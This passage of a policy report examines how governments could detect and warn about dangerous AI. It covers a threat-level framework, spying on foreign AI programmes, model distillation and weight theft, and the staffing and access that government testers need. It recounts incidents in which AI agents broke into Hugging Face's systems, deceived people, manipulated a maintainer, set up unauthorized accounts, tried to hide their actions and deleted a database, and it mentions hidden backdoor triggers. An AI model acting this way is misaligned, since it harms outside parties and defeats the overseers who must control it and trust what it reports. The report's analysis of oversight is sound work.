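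The method suits governments because officials already know how to use it. But while a satellite can photograph tanks gathering at a border, most of the signs on this list would first appear in a company's records, as a gap in a model's written reasoning or an unusual request for access. An intelligence agency couldn't watch for them without the company's data or a source inside the company.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also define six levels, from 0 to 5, and compare them with Britain's terrorism threat levels. They deliberately don't say which level applies today. But in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said some of the behaviors were already appearing in products, where people often dismissed them as glitches. If she is right, the world had passed level 1, which covers signs seen only in research.

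### Which level fits the summer of 2026

The table applies shortened versions of the definitions to the incidents at Hugging Face, in Australia, at Anthropic and at UK AISI.

| Level | Definition | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Only if a test that reaches real systems is still "controlled" |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | Yes, but the incidents look more like a pattern |
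| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication | Yes, if these tests count as real use |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; concealment; measurable harm | Partly |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is widespread | No |

An official who wanted to avoid alarm could argue for level 1, because every incident happened while a company or an institute was testing or training a model, and none involved an ordinary customer. This follows the wording closely but makes little sense to victims such as Hugging Face, which had to stop a real attack regardless of what OpenAI had intended its agents to do.

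If these incidents count as real use, level 3 fits well. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behaved similarly in several unrelated tests. UK AISI's comparison of three OpenAI models also suggests that the behavior was becoming more common, although only in simulation.

There is also a case for level 4. UK AISI's worst agent deceived people, manipulated a maintainer and set up unauthorized accounts, which arguably count as three indicators in one case. It also tried to hide what it had done. The break-in at Hugging Face did measurable harm.

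The definition of level 4 doesn't make clear whether an incident needs all of these features or only one. If one is enough, the coding assistant that deleted a database in 2025 would have put the world at level 4 before the framework existed. The paper describes that case as isolated and quickly contained, so it presumably wasn't meant to count as level 4.

In the Q&A, Verma gave a simpler rule, that a situation moves from level 3 to level 4 when people can no longer reverse it. By that rule, the summer's incidents were at level 3, since UK AISI stopped its agents within an hour of discovering them and Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems.

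People could also disagree about what the models were trying to do. Anthropic found that in all four of its incidents, Claude had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that thinks it is attacking a simulated company isn't obviously scheming against anyone. The evidence from UK AISI is harder to interpret. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test.

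Level 3 seems the best fit, because the incidents formed a pattern and affected outsiders, but people regained control. Still, reasonable officials could choose any level from 1 to 4 while agreeing on all the facts. An agency that wanted to use the framework would need to settle the definitions before the next incident, while nobody has a reason to prefer a particular answer.

The framework also doesn't yet set out what anyone should do at each level. Specific measures were planned for later publication. Until they are added, moving from level 3 to level 4 would be a strong statement but wouldn't oblige a company to pause a test or a government to do anything.

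### What the intelligence agencies told the public

The American intelligence community's main public warning is its annual threat assessment. In its finding about China's drive to adopt AI, the March 2026 edition treats the technology as a rival's tool. That finding is useful, and no AI company could have established it as well as the intelligence agencies did, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is dangerous in itself.

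It was also not ahead of the companies on how a rival might misuse a frontier model. Four months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude.

A yearly report is also too slow for this subject. Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6 Astra all came within six months of the March assessment. At UK AISI's February estimate of the doubling time, the hacking tasks models could do would be almost six times as long by the next assessment.

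The Five Eyes agencies timed their warning better. On 22 June they predicted that models would be capable of major cyberattacks within months, not years. UK AISI had used almost the same words in May to describe how quickly the length of tasks models could complete was doubling. The agencies' claim is bolder because events can prove it wrong.

Events mostly supported it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks later. In early September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its threshold for critical cyber risk.

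But the agencies told the public little that was new. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview eleven weeks before their statement, and UK AISI had published its first test results in April. The agencies may have known more than they said, since American ones reportedly had early access to Anthropic's models.

The statement's value probably came mostly from who made it. When an AI company warns that its product is dangerous, people may suspect it of advertising. A company director is more likely to take the same warning seriously when it comes from five governments. However, the agencies' advice to patch faster and control access was meant for organizations that might be attacked. It would not have prompted OpenAI or UK AISI to watch their own agents more closely, and those agents caused the best-known incidents of the following month.

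Three months before the British warning in December, OpenAI had announced that Astra was a critical cyber risk, so the company was again first to describe the ability. But the British warning added more, because Haigh could combine UK AISI's tests with what the NCSC knows about the defenses of British organizations. OpenAI knows its model well but has no comparable view of those defenses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), Haigh judged it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of the country's business networks on their own.

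The warning came too late for the Department for Work and Pensions, which was already in its fifth day of trying to restore online benefit services after an AI-assisted attack. The government hasn't said who was responsible, so it is impossible to tell whether an earlier warning would have helped.

Other organizations have a little more time. Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because they tend to trail the best closed models by four to six months. Astra came out in September 2026, so on those figures an open-weight model could match it as early as January 2027.

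## Foreign AI programmes and spying on AI companies

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so forecasting when an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra depends partly on knowing what Chinese developers are doing. An American company can download their models and read their papers, but it can't lawfully tap their phones or recruit one of their engineers as an informant, as an intelligence agency can.

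Foreign developers have caught up faster than American agencies expected. The best published estimates of the gap come from people who use no secret information.

### How an agency could follow a foreign programme

Chips are probably the easiest place to start when tracking a foreign AI programme. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and the United States restricts their sale to China, so smugglers leave a trail of shipments and payments. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025).

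Such cases reveal buyers and routes only for detected shipments, and the total may be far larger. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, though the company says it broke no trade laws. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 300,000 chips.

That many chips need a lot of electricity, which gives an agency a second thing to look for. Satellites can photograph a data center's cooling equipment and substations, from which an analyst can guess how much power the site uses. The analyst can then estimate the largest training run it could support:

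calculations = number of chips × calculations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A 100-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 Nvidia H100s, which need about 1.4 kilowatts each once servers and cooling are included. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so at 40 per cent of capacity the site would do about 2 × 10^26 in 90 days, twice the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. The 300,000 chips would fill more than four such sites. If an agency can't find that many sites in China, either the estimate is wrong or the chips are somewhere else.

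The chips that Chinese companies use could well be outside China. Data centers in other Asian countries have rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on this. A photograph also can't show whether the chips in a building are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

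Private researchers can also map AI data centers. In 2025, Strider, a commercial intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project published the addresses, computing capacity and operators of 207 Chinese AI data centers, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They also described a facility in Hainan about 30 yards underwater, where satellite images would show very little.

An agency can also track researchers' careers. If several specialists in one field stopped publishing at the same time and moved to a military institute, they might be working on a secret project. But researchers can start a secret project without changing jobs. Foreign agencies can meet Chinese researchers more easily when they go abroad, but this helps less than it used to. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work, according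 to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Intercepted messages and informants are the best sources on what a developer intends. They might reveal that its latest training run failed, or that the army has asked for its own version of a model. But an analyst who doesn't understand machine learning could mistake a major advance for routine work. Developers may also exaggerate their progress to the officials who fund them.

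Governments can measure a released model's abilities directly by testing it, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that a later joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, to be well behind the newest American models in cyber abilities. So at least one official finding on a Chinese model has become public since CAISI had to stop publishing in June.

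Tests of a developer's released models can miss faults in them, and they can't show what the developer hasn't released. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. One example would be a hidden trigger of the kind IARPA's TrojAI program looked for.

### Why training methods are harder to observe than buildings

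A large data center takes many months to build and stays in one place, so satellites can photograph it. A new training method may be a few pages of code that a small team tests on chips it already has, and satellite photographs would not show the discovery because the building would look the same.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek matched the method about five months later, in January 2025, and claimed to have trained its model for only $6 million.

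OpenAI's estimate of its lead was therefore about right, but it had expected an American company to catch up first. Katrina Mulligan, who handled the company's relations with national security officials, called the moment jarring for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. Experts in the technology were as surprised as the officials, so a shortage of technical knowledge inside the government can't fully explain the officials' surprise.

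The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan tasked the intelligence community with collecting and sharing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. Eleven months later, around the time of the Five Eyes warning, officials told VandeHei and Allen of Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to American ones, and sooner, than the agencies had expected.

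Officials rarely admit to forecasting errors, which makes this admission more believable. But VandeHei and Allen didn't report what the agencies had forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether they were wrong by a month or a year. The officials may also have wanted to alarm businesses that were slow to improve their defenses.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, launched Fugu Ultra, which sends each request to whichever publicly available model suits it. Sakana said that this combination, which uses American models, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos. If that is right, Sakana reached frontier performance without training a frontier model. Counting chips and measuring power use would have given an agency no warning, but it could have tested the product as soon as it came out.

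### How far behind foreign models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. They take a Chinese or open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find the first leading American model that scored as well:

gap = release date of the later model − release date of the first leading model with the same score

The result depends on which tests are chosen. UK AISI's estimate covers hacking, while Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many kinds of test. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has published its own estimate.

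| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, an earlier estimate | Open-weight models and the frontier, overall | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 | China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
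| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | The best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

These figures agree surprisingly well given that they measure different things, but they are less useful for predicting what happens next. In June, VandeHei and Allen reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one index and cost about a fifth as much to run. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the same index and the best American model scored 65, though the index had changed its methods in between. The outlet thinks the gap could now grow to nine months.

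All of these estimates leave out models that developers have not released. American companies have held back strong models for months, which would make the true gap larger. Chinese companies may do the same. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, told Axios that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans must have the best technology.

### What secret collection could add

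If anyone can calculate the gap by testing public models, an agency adds little by measuring it again with secret sources. It could add much more by finding out what explains the gap's size.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues from public data that the United States should have a lead of about 13 months because it has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training. The institute puts the actual lead at around half that and attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one.

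Sixteen is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, the institute's figures imply:

- 13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling
- 6.5 months ÷ 3.25 = 2 doublings, a fourfold advantage

Chinese developers are therefore doing about as well as they would with a quarter of America's computing power, although they appear to have only a sixteenth. Distillation could explain this fourfold difference, but so could better training methods or uncounted chips that were smuggled or rented. The public figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

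If distillation is the main cause, American companies could widen their lead by blocking the accounts that Chinese developers use, but this would do little if the cause is better methods. More testing can't settle which it is, but an informant who knew what data a Chinese developer had trained on could. This seems to be the best argument for spying on foreign AI programmes.

Secret sources might also show whether China would carry on if the United States paused, as Jay Clayton assumes, or whether a developer plans to stop publishing its models for free. The Chinese military is another obvious target. One annex of the House Homeland Security Committee's report covers Zhipu, the developer of GLM, and the Chinese military's cyber force. Another annex is classified, so voters can't judge how much the secret evidence adds.

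### Copying a model through its answers

Foreign agencies and companies can also spy on American AI developers, sometimes without breaking into their systems. A foreign developer can distill a model by opening many accounts, asking a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it costs much less than years of research.

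In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling Claude through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress comes from distillation. A House committee sided with Anthropic, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

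Companies can detect this more easily than intelligence agencies because the evidence is in their own customer records. Anthropic said in October that it had improved its defenses. Developers also hide more of a model's written reasoning, since an imitator can learn more from it than from the answer alone. That makes outside safety testing harder, because testers then depend even more on special access to read the reasoning.

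The government can use export controls, but these are imprecise. VandeHei and Allen report that they led to the June takedown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off American customers along with any foreign imitators.

### Stealing the model itself

A thief who takes a model's weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards. The weights of a frontier model fill a very large file, so limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold it could give defenders time to notice a theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte a second, stealing it would take more than eleven days.

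*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 study for RAND by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, compared the 126 protective measures in an earlier RAND report with existing security standards. It found that several, including limits on outgoing data, had no formal standard. A company can still use such measures, but an inspector would have trouble judging whether it had done so properly.

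Details of a company's AI infrastructure and training methods are worth stealing, as well as its model weights. In a 2024 indictment, prosecutors alleged that a Google engineer had copied more than 500 files about the company's AI infrastructure over a year while working for Chinese firms. According to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, he avoided Google's monitoring by pasting the material into a notes program and converting it to PDFs. A colleague allegedly used the engineer's badge in California to make it look as if he was at work. A few documents may be enough to explain a training method, which makes such methods easy to steal and hard to photograph.

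In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares the laboratories' security to Swiss cheese, a comparison he takes from a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. That report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and another that worked out a model's design from its chips' power consumption. That model was small, so the method might not work on a frontier model. Arnold, a political scientist, wants security clearances for staff and government audits of data centers that hold the riskiest models. He also thinks the FBI needs to help, because its job includes catching spies in the United States.

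### The recording device at OpenAI

The most prominent recent case is weaker evidence of foreign spying than it first seemed. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company used its own AI models to identify the device and trace it to an employee, then told the FBI, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Agents arrested the employee, a Saudi engineer, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

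Despite Clayton's early warnings, the October indictment charges the engineer only with intercepting conversations. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that on 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" in the case.

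Prosecutors have evidence that might support a more serious charge. They say they found 540 recordings on one of the defendant's devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. They also say he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government while he was recording, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His lawyer denies he has any special or covert ties to that government. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

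Whatever the court decides, OpenAI found the device itself, and nobody has said that an intelligence agency warned it. The room had no security camera until after the discovery, though OpenAI could have installed one without government help.

### Four ways to enforce security

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States makes other industries protect dangerous or sensitive things, such as nuclear plants, chemicals and medical records. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the cybersecurity industry, then described and rated four approaches for AI developers.

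| Approach | Who has to comply | Strongest penalty | Security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and a halt to training or release | High | High |
| Condition for federal contracts | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Loss of certification, with publicity | Medium-low | Low |
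| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, CAISI would become a regulator. Companies would report serious breaches within 72 hours, and teams from the NSA or CISA would try to break into their systems. Fines could be $100,000 or more for sloppy paperwork and would start at $10 million for a critical failure, with perhaps another $5 million for every day it went uncorrected.

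Mitch and colleagues don't recommend one approach over the others, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. But they rate only the first as strong enough to defend against hostile states. By that rating, voluntary cooperation is inadequate against Chinese intelligence, yet federal policy still relies mostly on it.

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The legal approach is weak in one respect because it would apply the strictest rules only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer calculations, a model could fall below that threshold and still be well worth stealing. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or replace it with tests of what a model can do.

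Voluntary help could still be valuable. Government teams that test defenses by attacking them can imitate Chinese and Russian methods known only from classified reports. They also spend longer on tests. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency, while commercial testers typically take two or three. However, CISA lost some of these staff in early 2025. AI companies may also be reluctant to invite officials in, since any weakness they find could lead to tighter regulation.

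### What agencies can share with companies

Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds of useful information:

- Strategic information tells executives which states are targeting AI companies and how hard they are trying. It helps a company decide how much to spend on security.
- Operational information describes a particular campaign and its methods, so that security managers can prepare for it.
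- Tactical information includes details such as the internet addresses an attacker is using. Security staff can block these at once.

One person from the industry said that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little strategic data. Secrecy could explain this. An address that an attacker has used against many victims is no great secret, but a judgement about what Beijing wants may come from one well-placed informant.

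Agencies can partly get around this with a tearline, a short version of a report that leaves out anything that could expose its source. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive emails to AI companies' staff:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline describing the campaign and sends it to one lead agency.
2. The lead agency passes it to the companies' security teams.
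3. The teams search their own records and report what they find, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the companies' names and sends the results back to the intelligence agency.
5. Companies that found signs of the attack receive more details.

The companies' reports in step 3 may be as useful to the government as the warning is to the companies. Anthropic can already see information that intelligence agencies would want. According to Frudd, the company reported in September 2026 that Iran's government had used Anthropic's models to track US Navy ships.

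A tearline works less well when the warning concerns one person. Suppose an informant in a foreign ministry tells the CIA that an engineer at an American company is a spy. If the company dismisses the engineer the next day, the ministry will ask who knew. The agency may therefore wait while the engineer goes on copying files.

Giving company staff security clearances lets agencies tell them more, but the staff can read the material only in a secure room and can't repeat it to most of their colleagues. A security chief might learn how a foreign intelligence service plans to break in but be unable to explain to the engineers why they must rebuild part of the system. Google has experience of handling classified information, but newer companies may not have the facilities. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a clearance.

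The US government may not have warned Nvidia about a suspected Chinese spy. US officials reportedly believe that China recruited a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to gather information and perhaps to push for sales of the best chips to China. She ran Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not believed she was a spy, and that the government had never given him a "defensive intelligence briefing" about her, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.

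Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, and it isn't clear when officials began to suspect her. If they suspected her while Megaspeed was buying chips, they may have stayed silent to protect an investigation. That could have made sense for the investigators even if it harmed the country.

A clear warning doesn't always stop companies from buying risky technology. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee said publicly that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural phone carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and taxpayers later spent billions of dollars to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee fears the same will happen with Chinese AI models, because American businesses already use them widely for much the same reasons.

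## How a state could build the missing capacity

A government can warn businesses about a dangerous AI model only if its staff can test the model and someone in authority will listen to them. To do this, the government needs skilled people, computing power in secure facilities, the right to access models and company records, a process for turning findings into warnings, and the authority to act.

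No government has all five. Britain has good testers but no legal power over the companies, while the European Union has the legal power but few testers. The United States has divided the work between a civilian center with little money and an intelligence agency that keeps its results secret.

### Britain, Europe and the American split

UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it and had him report directly to Downing Street. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

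The AI Security Institute is a civilian body, a directorate of the science department. But the intelligence agencies were involved from the start. The director of GCHQ sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and GCHQ's cyber security centre later helped build the institute's hardest test.

The British government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or free speech. Four months later the US government also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, now called CAISI. The name changes mattered less than the fact that British testers kept publishing while CAISI had to stop.

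The British institute also has about eight times CAISI's yearly budget, according to AP. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It planned for about 140 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of the office's five units dealt with AI safety. In 2025 the office offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess the most dangerous models. It could easily have no staff available to use its right to examine a model.

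In the United States, CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and the NSA runs the classified cyber tests. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, suggests a clearer division. CAISI would become the government's hub for AI expertise. The NSA would help companies with security and tell CAISI how well AI performs in the agency's own code-breaking work, which no outside tester could find out.

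This would require CAISI's staff to get security clearances and other agencies to send them secret data. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that no usable arrangements for this exist yet, and that creating them might be harder than gathering the intelligence.

### Skilled people

Most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and an AI company can offer an experienced researcher several times that. UK AISI's job advertisements have offered technical staff between £65,000 and about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but modest for the industry. The institute still recruited senior people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They probably came partly because they could study unreleased models from several rival developers, which no single company can offer, and because ministers were listening to the institute.

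OpenAI's blueprint suggests giving CAISI the hiring powers the Commerce Department used to staff CHIPS for America, its semiconductor program. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this would speed up hiring but not close the pay gap. A House bill implies funding of roughly $100 million a year. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million for 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person, including all costs other than pay.

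Hiring from the industry creates conflicts of interest. Almost everyone who can do this work learned it at a frontier company, so many testers will be judging a former employer or a company they hope to join. The usual remedies are to keep officials off cases that involve a former employer and to make them wait before joining a company they have tested. A long wait would deter some good candidates.

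A reserve of experts from outside government might be a cheaper way to get help. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the federal personnel office until 3 October to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of such experts. The White House text doesn't specify how many experts there should be, who would pay them or how they would get clearances.

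Routine testing needs permanent staff, so a reserve would be most useful after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators need extra people for a few weeks. But many of the best-qualified reservists would work for AI companies, perhaps including the one under investigation.

Governments can also buy in expertise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions that could serve either a good or a harmful purpose, which the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

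Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Having such a test is useful for CAISI, which has so few staff. However, Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought nearly half of Scale in 2025.

### Testing seven models in a month

A rough calculation shows how many testers a government might need. Developers announced at least seven notable models in September 2026. Suppose a law had required the government to test each of them for a full 30 days before release:

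teams at work = models released per month × months per test = 7 × 1 = 7

One team could not have tested two of these models in turn, because no two releases in September were 30 days apart.

The size of a team is a guess. Suppose each has ten people:

- three who test hacking
- two who test knowledge of biology and chemistry
- two who look for signs of loss of control
- one who tries to get past the safeguards
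- one engineer who keeps the tests running
- one leader, who also writes the report

Testers also need time to build new tests, train and take holidays. If this takes up a third of their year, keeping ten testers at work requires employing 15. Adding one manager, lawyer or security officer for every five testers brings the team to 18. Seven such teams would need 126 staff and cost about $43 million a year, based on Egan and colleagues' assumption of $342,000 per person.

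| Staff | Full teams | Models tested for 30 days, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 (what CAISI's $10 million would pay for) | 1 | 1 |
| 100 (Egan and colleagues' proposal) | 5 | 5 |
| 184 (Fist and colleagues' proposal) | 10 | 7 |

The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that OpenAI's proposed testing requirement, which lapses if CAISI misses its deadline, would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test, and weakest when its testers are busiest. The example supports this, since CAISI's 29 staff could have tested one model properly and left the other six untested, or given each of the seven about a week's worth of full testing.

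The figure of 126 staff could be too high. Not every notable model is powerful enough to need a test, and if only three of the seven were, 54 staff would be enough. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations with a small staff, so its tests must have been shorter or narrower than those assumed here. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out models that companies keep for themselves and updates to models already on sale.

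The Institute for Security and Technology's point also depends on what happens when the testers are late. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. A shortage of testers would then delay models for a while, giving companies a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI, or perhaps for an easier test.

### Computing power in secure facilities

Ordinary testing is fairly cheap. The fastest run through UK AISI's hardest hacking simulation cost $50, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $50,000.

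Governments are short of computers that can handle classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may have to ask classified questions, which rules out the developer's ordinary servers. The developer also has good reason not to give a copy of its model to every agency that asks, so the tests need to run on a computer that both the government and the developer trust.

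Governments can test private companies' AI models on classified systems. American nuclear weapons scientists began testing Claude in a top-secret computing environment in 2024. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI access to similar facilities, which it could own, borrow or rent. The Institute for Security and Technology agrees that CAISI needs them, but expects them to be difficult to buy and secure, and to strain its budget more than computing power would.

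CAISI could probably get computing power more quickly by borrowing it. In NSPM-11, a White House memo, Trump gave officials until 3 September to plan high-security computing centers for the national security agencies, along with a "test range" for trying out AI systems. Congress would still have to fund both. Trump addressed the memo to 15 officials, not including the secretary of commerce, who is responsible for CAISI. The planners could consult other agencies "as appropriate", so CAISI might get time on these machines, but no agency has to offer it.

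techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and access to their models for a new British government biosecurity program, to which the government is contributing £165 million. This help gets British scientists started quickly, but the program might someday have to criticize a company that is also one of its major supporters.

### A right of access

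UK AISI relies on agreements with developers. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Press reports the following spring suggested that several had been slow to do so, but by the end of 2024 the institute had tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It now also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Voluntary access has therefore worked better than sceptics might have expected, but it mostly gives officials access to models. They also need records like those in which OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble.

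Fist and colleagues propose placing CAISI staff inside the frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. METR has six people at Anthropic. If CAISI sent that many to each of about five companies, it would need 30 people, but its whole budget would pay for only 29.

The officials would also need some legal protection so that a company couldn't send them away for asking awkward questions. Fist and colleagues propose letting CAISI pay for some of the companies' safety research, for example by subsidizing computing power for alignment teams. This would give the companies a reason to cooperate, but CAISI would be funding the people it was checking and might be reluctant to report that their work had failed.

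The partnerships that NSPM-11 calls for are mainly meant to protect companies from spies and from foreign developers who copy their models. The NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies may share intelligence, help vet staff, take part in simulated attacks and do security research that the companies couldn't do alone. Officials would learn a good deal about the companies through this work, but the White House text covers only "willing" companies and gives officials no right to inspect anything.

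In the European Union, the Commission has the right to test models and may appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. This could partly make up for the AI Office's shortage of testers, since the Commission could appoint a group like METR without the developer's invitation. The experts would still have no access to a prototype that a company never meant to sell, because the law exempts research.

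A bill before Congress would give the government a little more information about what happens inside AI companies. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. The department would need staff with enough expertise to notice what was missing from the summaries.

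### Turning findings into warnings

Britain recently showed how quickly testers can reach a national leader. On 29 November 2026 the directors of UK AISI sent the prime minister a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It described the growing risks, including the possibility that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human involvement. The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of Parliament, and his office published it that afternoon.

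The directors' warning quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* is a good model because a minister can understand it and outside scientists can argue with it. The directors believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but admitted that they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

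The warning's effect is less clear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. Still, a committee chaired by the prime minister can at least make decisions when the next warning arrives.

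In the United States, Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. This would cost almost nothing, but it would carry the same risk of political interference as the center's informal reporting to the White House. Publishing each warning within a day, as Britain did, would be a good protection against that interference. Anything that would help an attacker could go in a secret annex.

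The AI Act provides a more formal route. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the Union. The scientists don't work for the Commission, so officials would find it harder to silence them. But they depend on what they can learn from outside the companies or through the AI Office.

Warnings about foreign models require a different process because the relevant intelligence is spread across agencies. The NSA may have an intercepted message and the CIA an informant's report, and an analyst at one agency may never see the other's material. Fist and colleagues propose putting officers from the NSA, the CIA and the FBI in one organization that deals only with Chinese technology. They would also give analysts there and at several other agencies all the raw intelligence on the subject, and hire private AI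 specialists to help interpret it.

An analyst who could read everything would be more likely to notice that a smuggled shipment of chips and a new military project were connected. But a disloyal analyst with the same access could expose far more sources. Agencies separate their secrets for this reason, and they would probably resist giving anyone such broad access.

### Authority to act

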